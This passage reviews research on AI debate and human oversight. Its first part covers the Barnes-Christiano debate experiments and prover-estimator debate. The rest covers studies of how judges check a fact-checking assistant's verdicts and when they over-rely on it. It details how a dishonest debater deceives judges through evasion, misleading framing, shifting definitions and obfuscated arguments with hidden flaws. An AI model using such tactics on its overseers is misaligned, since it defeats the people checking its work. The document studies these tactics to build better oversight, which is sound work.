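In the most detailed study of how a dishonest debater gets round the rules, people played every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran the experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and describe them in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one by any means they could.

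At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts, but they rushed. The team then brought in able, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but they were still unreliable after spending about an hour on a debate. So the team set a target of more than 90% correct judgements within ten minutes, and began debating among themselves. Whenever a dishonest strategy worked, they changed the rules to block it. This produced a detailed list of tricks and possible remedies, but no accuracy figures on how well each remedy worked.

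#### Evasion and misleading framing

The dishonest debater's simplest trick was to avoid the question. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added another question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered.

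Framing was harder to deal with. A dishonest debater would divide a problem up in the wrong way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater that spent its turns attacking this case never built its own, and seemed to do worse. The team therefore required both sides to present a case and attack the other's at the same time.

The debaters also had to narrow the dispute. Each side supported its answer with two to four short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This stopped evasive debaters from changing the subject, but when every claim in a misleading case was true, the honest debater had no false claim to pick.

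Barnes and Christiano's remedy, in *Debate update*, published at the end of 2020, is to add one more question to every round that either side can dispute: given everything said in this round, which answer is better? For example, a debater might argue that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C because they contain more of it than blueberries. The comparison is true, so the opponent instead disputes whether it supports the answer.

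The whole debate is also about which answer is better rather than whether a statement is true. Some statements are hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king, but a judge can still say which of two answers is more accurate and more helpful.

#### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

With only 250 characters for an argument, debaters had to use phrases with several possible meanings. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it:

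- If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the total displacement increases, so the tub need not overflow.
- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase.

The argument fails under either definition, but when the honest debater attacked one step, the dishonest debater switched to the definition that made that step true. Explaining the switch took more space than the honest debater had, and judges found the explanation hard to follow.

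Cross-examination was meant to stop this. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from the point at which the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which step will be attacked, so it can't pick the convenient definition. In this case, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says it does, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, and if the copy says it doesn't, the step to overflowing. The debater may ask several times and show the judge any conflicting answers. The judge doesn't see most of the questioning, so it takes little of the judge's time.

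An experimenter can easily copy an AI debater by running the model again with only the earlier part of the transcript. Human debaters cannot forget what they have heard, so Barnes and colleagues asked them to go back and replay a debate whenever an answer had changed, which depended on good faith. They thought cross-examination helped in practice, but warned that it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, which could make training unstable.

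The rules also required judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, to rule against any debater they caught lying or misleading, and to accept any claim that both sides accepted. Looking for proof of a lie is easier than weighing two whole cases. But a debater may get no credit for becoming somewhat more honest, which could make honesty harder for an AI model to learn.

### Flaws that nobody can find

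All of these rules assume that the honest debater can find the mistake in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an argument so long that neither side knows where the mistake is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Prime numbers provide a small example. Take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and argues as follows:

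1. If the number were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ten contains one.
2. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. Neither debater knows which.
3. The honest debater has to choose a range to dispute, and has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the right one.
4. The dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The honest debater has to guess again.

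After three rounds, the chance that the honest debater is still searching a range that contains the factor is 1 in 1,000, and a number this hard to factor would need hundreds of rounds. Once the honest debater guesses wrong, everything the dishonest debater says about the remaining ranges is true, so the judge checks the last claim, finds it correct, and rules for the wrong answer.

Some long arguments are sound, so the judge can't solve this by distrusting all of them. Suppose the honest debater gives a many-step proof that the quick test works, and the dishonest debater replies that one of the steps must be wrong but can't say which. The judge now sees the same thing as before: a long argument, an opponent who can't locate an error, and a step that turns out to be correct. Checking every step would show whether the proof is sound, but then the debate would have saved no work.

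Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so it means little that the opponent's ranges look empty. The physics arguments worried them more because those arguments had no similar weakness to point out. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim and repeats the process many times, without needing to know which claims are false.

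An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to refute it, which is a serious objection to the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The problem matters most for long proofs, large computer programs and complicated plans. Mistakes are much harder to hide in a short debate about a story, with quotations.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to handle an argument with a hidden flaw is to make the debaters write out the complete argument, as in the doubly-efficient debate of 2023, but this loses the advantage of examining only a small part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol that keeps this advantage. The honest side only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

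One debater, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each claim. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim, and the rounds continue until a human can judge what remains. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it has exposed.

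In the prime number example, the estimator starts by rating the number as almost certainly not prime. When the prover claims that each of ten ranges is empty, the estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, on the basis that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. The prover has to show that one of these figures is wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. The range it picks is probably empty, so the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points, and by about 1 point after another division. The prover earns almost nothing for these small errors. It also loses most of its opening reward, which depends on its answer agreeing with the estimator's first estimate.

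An honest prover is protected differently, by a possible reward that grows each round and a human who judges the last claim directly. If the estimator keeps giving true claims unfairly low probabilities, the prover can win back more at the end than it lost in earlier rounds.

The main assumption is that the honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change too much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would disappear only if a quarter of the favourable studies were flawed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, a 1% chance of error in each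 step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

The protocol rejects even a correct case if the prover can't find a stable argument for it, which sacrifices some correct answers for safety. A false argument loses on average, whether or not it is stable. The prover must also be able to answer the smaller claims itself, and the estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. This extra computation grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so a round can contain only a few.

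These are mathematical results about idealised debaters. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The proof also assumes that human judgement is reliable on small questions, which the experiments with real judges give reason to doubt.

### A sample set of rules

The rules below would suit a question about a long document that several human judges have no time to read. Nobody has tested them together. The ban on new evidence in the last round is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, since debaters who take their turns simultaneously could not respond to evidence introduced then.

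| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Both sides open with a case for their own answer. | An honest debater who only attacks lets the other side frame the question. |
| There are three rounds, and both sides write simultaneously. | Neither side gets the second speaker's advantage, and each can criticise in the second round and defend itself in the third. |
| Each turn has at most 150 words, and software returns anything longer. | Nobody can win by writing more, and the judge reads no more than 900 words. |
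| Half the judges, chosen at random, see one side first, and half see the other. | Any preference for a position cancels out across the group. |
| Software deletes any quotation that does not match the document. | Judges may believe an invented quotation even when it carries a warning. |
| Before the third round, each side may question a copy of its opponent from the end of the first round and quote the reply. | A debater cannot change the meaning of its words once it knows which claim is under attack. |
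| Neither side may add new evidence in the third round. | The other side would have no chance to answer it. |
| Judges do not question the debaters. | Questions did not improve accuracy, and without them every judge can read the same transcript. |
| Judges say which answer is better and how sure they are. | A list of true statements can still support the worse answer. |
| Judges stay close to 50% if a case depends on a long chain of steps that nobody has checked. | One hidden mistake could make the conclusion wrong, and the opponent may be unable to find it. |

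## Choosing between search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores

Most AI assistants give one answer instead of arguing for two. Whoever sets up the judging has to decide how much to show of the searches, selected passages and reasoning behind that answer. In a Google DeepMind study published in October 2025 and later revised, Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of people different parts of the same fact-checking assistant's output. Judges who were fairly new to the task did best with search results and quotations but no verdict. More practised judges did about as well with no help.

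### The sentences and the assistant

The judges checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers' example of a typical sentence is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Judges could read the whole answer, which identifies the elements as phosphorus and nitrogen.

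Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. In her 2024 talk, Bridgers called this a "sandwich" set-up because the assistant is more accurate than the judges but less accurate than the experts.

The researchers recruited the judges through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Judges could search the web themselves. They could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the researchers counted the last three as "Inaccurate". The researchers counted it as a mistake if a judge said they could not confidently assess a sentence.

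The researchers had trained the assistant on examples written by people. It followed the same five steps as in the strawberry example. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Each search returned short snippets from about five pages, and the assistant took its quotations from those snippets. It called a sentence "Accurate" only if it found every claim in it accurate.

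The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left 33 on average. The assistant's final verdict was the most common one among these, and its confidence score was the share of outputs that agreed. If 20 of 33 outputs had the verdict "Accurate", for example, the confidence score was 61%. The score could not fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts. A second model, trained on people's preferences between outputs, chose which of the agreeing outputs to show the judges.

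### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The assistant's verdicts were 87.7% accurate over the whole set. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people judged the same sentences without help and were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had an average of 5.5 judgements, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy to 80.6%, although it is 84.7% in the paper's appendix. By either figure, replacing the assistant with people would have made the results worse.

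Jain and colleagues used confidence-based routing, which accepts the assistant's verdict when the assistant's confidence is above a threshold and asks people about the rest. With the threshold at 62%, people judged 280 sentences. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority vote of unaided judges was right on 71.3%. Routing raised accuracy on the whole set from the assistant's 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.012).

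The 280 uncertain sentences make up 14.6% of the set, and people were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the assistant. Multiplying the two gives 1.6 points, which is the whole improvement from routing. Routing therefore needs a confidence score that is lower when the assistant is more likely to be wrong, and people whose accuracy falls less than the assistant's on the same sentences. Better displays can add only a little under this arrangement, since raising judges' accuracy on the uncertain sentences by 10 points adds about 1.5 points overall.

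The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% may be slightly too high for new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the assistant alone.

### Which display helped

The second wave tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though it was less accurate than they were on those sentences. The researchers divided a pool of judges into ten separate groups, averaging 72 participants each. One group worked without help. The other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output, with a warning that it might be misleading.

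One group saw only the search results. Another also saw the quotations the assistant had selected as evidence. A third saw two opposing cases in a one-turn debate. The remaining six saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The table gives the average accuracy of individual judges on the 280 uncertain sentences for five of the ten groups.

| What judges saw | Accuracy | Compared with no help |
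|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | |
| Search results | 68.7% | Not significantly different (p = 0.61) |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | Significantly better (p = 0.023) |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts (the full output without the confidence score) | 69.8% | Not significantly different |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | Not significantly different (p = 0.37) |

Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly improved average accuracy. But the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group, and each added comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The strictest common correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below 0.006.

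Evidence also did significantly better than the debate (p = 0.003) and a verdict with a confidence score (p = 0.043), but not significantly better than the other six displays, including the search results alone. The averages therefore give modest support to the idea that quotations help, and weaker support to the idea that they help more than the assistant's full output. Separating the sentences the assistant got right from those it got wrong gives a stronger reason to prefer quotations.

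### When the assistant was right and when it was wrong

| What judges saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Full output without the confidence score | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |

The 45% is calculated from other figures in the study. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences and wrong on 39.5%, and judges who saw the full output averaged 69.8%. If they scored 86% when it was right, they scored about 45% when it was wrong (0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 = 69.8). A rough conversion of the study's regression results gives about 43%.

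Suppose each of the 280 sentences gets one judgement. The assistant is right on about 170 of them and wrong on about 110. Judges who see the full output make about 25 more correct judgements than they would unaided when the assistant is right, but 18 fewer when it is wrong, a net gain of 7. Judges who see the evidence make about 14 more when the assistant is right and 3 more when it is wrong, a net gain of 17.

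The evidence did not reduce judges' accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong. The small rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could be chance, but it may also have occurred because the assistant can find a useful quotation and draw the wrong conclusion from it, while a judge who sees only the quotation can still draw the right one. Search results and quotations can also mislead, for example when the assistant leaves out an important passage.

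#### Reasoning and verdicts

When the assistant was wrong about a sentence, judges over-relied on it if they saw its verdicts with its reasoning (p < 0.001) or its overall verdict with a confidence score (p = 0.042).

A verdict on its own, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on those sentences, but not by a statistically significant amount. These displays may still be unsafe, since at least one of the results only narrowly missed the usual cut-off of p = 0.05. Hiding the verdict also does little if the reasoning reveals it. For example, a judge can infer the assistant's verdict after reading that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg.

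#### Confidence scores

A confidence score might prevent over-reliance by warning the judge when a verdict is weak. The assistant's scores were fairly accurate, and the judges were told they could read a score as the chance that the verdict was right. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the score was never above 62% and the screen described it as low, so a judge who took it at face value would have treated the verdict as little better than chance.

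The warning made little difference. Judges who saw the full output and the score were right 84% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 86% without the score. When the assistant was wrong, they still did significantly worse than unaided judges (p < 0.001). By the same rough conversion as before, they were right about 46% of the time on those sentences, compared with 43% without the score. A score that is useful for choosing which sentences people should check may therefore do little to help them check those sentences.

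#### Search results alone

Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor harmed judges. Jain and colleagues suggest that judges may have ignored the results. However, judges who saw only search results spent longer on each sentence than any other group, which suggests that they read the results but had trouble finding what they needed. Much of the assistant's value may lie in picking out the few relevant passages, although the difference between search results alone and search results with selected quotations was not statistically significant.

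### When a verdict is worth showing

The full output does better when the assistant is right and the evidence does better when it is wrong, so the choice depends on how often the assistant is right. Let *p* be the share of items it gets right. The expected accuracy of a judge with each display is then:

- Search results and evidence: 79.3*p* + 64.0(1 − *p*)
- Full output without the confidence score: 86*p* + 45(1 − *p*)

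The two are equal when 6.7*p* = 19(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 74%. Below that, judges do better with the evidence, and above it they do better with the full output. This threshold is calculated from the study's figures, and the researchers did not test it. It assumes that each display has the same effect on other items as it had on these 280, which is unlikely to be exactly true because items that the assistant usually gets right are probably easier for people too.

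If the assistant is right that often, is it worth asking a person at all? The next table compares the two displays with accepting the assistant's verdict automatically.

| How often the assistant is right | Judge with evidence | Judge with full output | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.7% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 60.5% (the 280 sentences) | 73.3% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| 74% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 74% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80% |
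| 90% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 90% |

Once the assistant is right 80% of the time, accepting its verdict is more accurate than asking one person who has seen the full output. Under the same assumption, showing the full output is the best of the three options only when the assistant is right on about 74% to 76% of items. Majority votes would widen that range, because several judges are more accurate than one.

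A later experiment by the same team fits this calculation. The team gave judges the evidence when the assistant's confidence was low and the full output when it was medium, and accepted the assistant's verdict when it was high. This was no more accurate than routing with a single display. The researchers think this is because, at higher confidence, the assistant is more accurate than people whatever they are shown.

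Average accuracy may also be the wrong target. People often check an AI system to catch its mistakes, and missing a mistake may do more harm than rejecting a correct verdict. If errors on the items the assistant got wrong count three times as much as other errors, the assistant must get about 89% of items right, rather than 74%, before judges do better with its full output than with the evidence.

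### Why two opposing cases did not help

The debate display showed two opposing outputs, each complete with its own searches, evidence, reasoning and verdict. Showing a single full output caused over-reliance, but showing two opposing ones did not. However, the debate display did not improve accuracy when the assistant was right, and average accuracy with it was slightly lower than without help.

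Both effects may have the same cause. A judge who sees one verdict can accept it without weighing the arguments, which helps when the verdict is right and does harm when it is wrong. Judges who see two verdicts can't defer to the assistant in this way, because they don't know which one it reached more often. They can benefit only by working out which case is better.

Choosing between the two opposing cases was probably hard. Together they had twice as much text as the next longest display, and judges may have stopped reading. Neither case replied to the other, so a judge had to find the flaw in a bad argument without help. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for a side. They picked the best-scoring output for each verdict from the 50 outputs for each sentence. On the uncertain sentences, at least 38% of the usable outputs had reached the less common verdict, so both cases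 could look reasonable, but neither was written to expose the other's mistakes.

The study did not test these explanations separately. Its judges could use the web, and its result resembles the 2022 reading experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which people who could open the source gained from quotations but not from arguments. Studies of contrastive explanations have also found that such explanations reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This study's result counts against showing people two long, unconnected cases, but it provides little evidence about debates in which trained debaters answer each other.

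### Combining routing with evidence

The ten groups were too small to provide several judgements of every sentence, so the researchers repeated the evidence display with 264 people, which gave each uncertain sentence about six judgements. Individual judges were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right 84.5%.

When the researchers combined these majority verdicts with the assistant's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. That was significantly better than the 89.3% they obtained with unaided judges (p = 0.001), and 3.6 points better than the assistant alone. This result shows that an assistant can help people correct its verdicts even on a task where it is usually more accurate than they are.

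It is less clear how much of the last 2 points came from the evidence. Everyone from the earlier groups could join the repeat, so many of its judges had already practised the task, whereas the 89.3% came from the first wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed, and the results of their final wave suggest that it did.

### Paying judges to be right

Alongside the second wave, the researchers tested whether a bonus would make judges more careful. New groups of judges worked without help, with the evidence, or with the full output minus the confidence score. Anyone who completed at least six judgements and got 80% of them right earned the bonus, which was equal to their hourly pay.

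The bonus did not significantly raise average accuracy in any of the three groups. Unaided judges went from 67.3% to 68.9%, and judges with the evidence from 73.3% to 72.4%. With the bonus, judges with the evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unaided judges (p = 0.35).

The bonus did seem to help unaided judges on the harder sentences. On those the assistant got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this was barely significant (p = 0.049). Judges who saw the full output still did much worse on those sentences than unaided judges offered the same bonus (p < 0.001). Earlier research found that larger rewards reduce over-reliance, so this result may depend on the task or the size of the bonus. It still suggests that lack of effort is not the only cause of over-reliance, and that an organisation should not count on incentives to fix a display that steers judges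 towards an answer.

### Judges with more practice

For the third wave, the researchers recruited from the same pool again. By then, people in it had more experience with this task and with similar ones run by other teams. Four experiments, with about 471 people in each, covered all 1,918 sentences. Unaided judges were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave and slightly better than the less practised judges had done with the evidence.

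The evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Without the score, the full output was not significantly worse than no help on those sentences.

The table shows the combined system's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, depending on who judged the 280 uncertain ones. All the human figures are based on majority votes.

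| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|
| The assistant | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence display, open to earlier judges | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, full output without confidence score | 89.3% |
| Third wave, full output with confidence score | 88.9% |

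Unaided judges in the third wave brought the system to 90.3%, about halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%. The comparison is rough because the third wave collected fewer judgements per sentence. Practice also may not fully explain the improvement, since the people who kept coming back may have been better at the task from the start.

Both the bonus and the third wave suggest that evidence helps less when the judges are better. Someone who has learned to search for a fact gains little when the assistant does it for them, but can still be talked out of a correct answer. An organisation with experienced fact-checkers therefore can't assume that a display tested on newcomers will help them, and a display that helps new staff may need to change as they improve.

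### Routing on other tasks

Confidence-based routing worked on these sentences because the assistant's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and because people did better than the assistant on the sentences it was unsure about. Neither condition is guaranteed elsewhere. The assistant was based on a model from 2024, and people may outperform a stronger one on fewer sentences.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Jain and new collaborators tested routing on a wider range of questions, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of unaided people. Routing reached 69.3%, but the experiment was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the model alone from chance.

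People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could not have improved on the model by more than that. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than a random number would. The routing rules accepted the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

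The same experiment also tested showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points when the model was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not significant. The paper describes this as over-reliance, but it would not count as over-reliance in the 2025 study, because people did no worse than they had without help.

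Jain is one of the researchers who left Google DeepMind and founded Sampura Research in 2026. Its job listing, *Founding Member of Technical Staff*, describes an $11 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $4 million is still a pledge. The organisation plans to measure systematically which ways of judging AI outputs work, and to build judges that developers can use when training and testing their models. It uses "judge" to mean a person, an AI system or a combination of the two.

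Some of its researchers contributed to a larger test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), which collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe actions by AI agents, deception and bias. Majority votes by groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Claude wrong on 12.7%, so perfectly routing each item to either the people or Claude would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

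The rules they tried fell far short of that. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Combining people and AI could have improved accuracy substantially, but the confidence scores were not a good guide to when to rely on the people and when to rely on the model.

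With help from an AI, people were less accurate on the questions it got wrong. One display showed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale and no confidence score. On the questions Claude got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with this display. In another display, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers for people to review. On the questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the displays caused the drops, but both drops are large, and showing Claude's answers in random order without confidence scores did not prevent the first.

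Both displays showed the judge the AI's proposed answers. Neither showed search results and quotations on their own, which Shi and colleagues call a promising place to start because of the 2025 result. That result comes from single factual sentences that anyone can look up. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of a quotation would be when judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe or whether a model is lying.

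## Explaining both verdicts, withholding the verdict, or asking the judge first

A designer can make judges less likely to accept a wrong verdict by explaining both possible verdicts, by hiding the assistant's verdict, or by having judges answer before they see any advice. Each method can also make judges more likely to answer incorrectly when the assistant is right.

### Explaining both verdicts

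Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues tested contrastive explanation in 2023, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They hired 80 people and gave each of them 20 claims to check, half true and half false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers. Sixteen people worked in each of five conditions:

- The claim with no help.
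- The claim with ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia.
- One explanation by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model), which had the same ten paragraphs and gave a verdict.
- Two explanations by ChatGPT side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.
- The ten paragraphs together with the single explanation.

ChatGPT's own verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table sorts claims by whether that verdict was right, even for judges who never saw it. The two figures marked as calculated are rough averages of the other columns.

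| What judges saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | About 69% (calculated) |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% | About 77% (calculated) |

Judges took 1.0 minute per claim with the single explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs, and were about equally accurate overall. But they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and when the explanation was wrong they did worse than judges with no help. Judges given both the explanation and the paragraphs took as long as those who had only the paragraphs. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, not significantly above the 35% with the explanation alone.

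Adding the opposing explanation raised judges' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right (p = 0.008). As with the opposing cases in the Google DeepMind study, judges could no longer copy a verdict. Choosing between the explanations was hard because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, when he ranks fifth. ChatGPT's case against the claim gave the correct rank, while its case for it repeated "third" and cited Wikipedia. Nothing in the two texts showed which rank was invented, and some judges believed the wrong one.

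On these figures, one explanation gives higher average accuracy than two if the model is right more than 60% of the time, and higher than the paragraphs if it is right more than about 70% of the time. The second threshold is close to the 74% calculated earlier for quotations and the full output in the Google DeepMind experiment. A designer who cares most about catching the model's errors might still prefer two explanations, though judges with the paragraphs caught nearly as many errors, and two explanations were not significantly better than the paragraphs in either column. Each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

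### Evidence for and against each option

Both of ChatGPT's explanations were written to persuade. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed that systems stop recommending answers and help people test their own. He describes two advisers, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Of more than 100 people at a talk, all but three said they would prefer Prudence.

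Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI, and illustrates it with the diagnosis of a skin lesion:

1. The system considers seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that are likely, without ranking them.
2. The doctor chooses one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The system lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location and colour, scarring, and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itchiness, and a recent change of colour).
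4. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way, then decides.

The proposal draws on research into how experts make decisions. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller argues that a recommendation hinders this process because the system supplies the conclusion and only the evidence for it.

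When a factual claim has two possible verdicts, Miller's proposal is close to contrastive explanation, because evidence against "Accurate" is evidence for "Inaccurate". The main differences are that judges in Miller's proposal see separate pieces of evidence instead of two persuasive texts, and that they choose what to examine.

Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than following a recommendation. He intends the method for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where someone has time to explore the options.

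#### Two tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to estimate whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about the house and a measure called the weight of evidence, which shows how strongly each fact supports or counts against a price:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the price is high ÷ probability of the fact if it is not)

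Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 20% of other houses do. A fireplace is then three times as likely in a high-priced house, so its weight is log 3, a positive number. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and a negative weight counts against a high price.

One group saw the model's predicted price and the weights for it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction. A third saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction, and it made the most accurate decisions. It agreed with wrong predictions less often than the first group, but was slightly more likely to miss correct ones. It also missed fewer correct predictions than the second group. Hiding a verdict but showing only the evidence for it therefore seems to be a poor compromise.

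A second test was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) gave 375 people 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked them to estimate how likely each was to earn more than the median income. One group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. The other groups got no help, a recommended probability, the evidence shown automatically, or both the recommendation and the evidence.

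Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error (the Brier score), so lower is better and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The group with the buttons averaged 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only the recommendation. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.154), but they give no sign that Miller's approach helped. People with the buttons also took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than people without help, and only 63% opened the evidence every time.

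People who had any kind of AI help mentioned fewer facts when explaining their decisions. Those without help mentioned 3.1 facts on average, and those with the buttons mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people may hand over some of their thinking to an AI system even when it makes no recommendation.

The two experiments differ in the task, the way they presented the evidence and whether people had to ask for it, so it is hard to say why the results conflict. Kornowicz's statistical model was also not much better at the task than the participants, so they had little to gain from it. Neither experiment studied experts making important decisions, the setting Miller had in mind.

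### Withholding the assistant's assessment

A designer can also hide the assistant's assessment altogether. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out when this is a good idea and tested their answer on fact-checking. The figures below come from their August 2026 revision.

Their assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, gave each statement a score, *x*, for the probability that it was true. The researchers adjusted the scores so that, for example, 70% of statements with a score of 0.7 really were true. They then measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see a score of *x*. Accepting the assistant's verdict without asking anyone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The choice for each statement follows from comparing the two:

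- If *V*(*x*) is lower than the assistant's own accuracy, accept the assistant's verdict.
- If *V*(*x*) is higher, ask a person.

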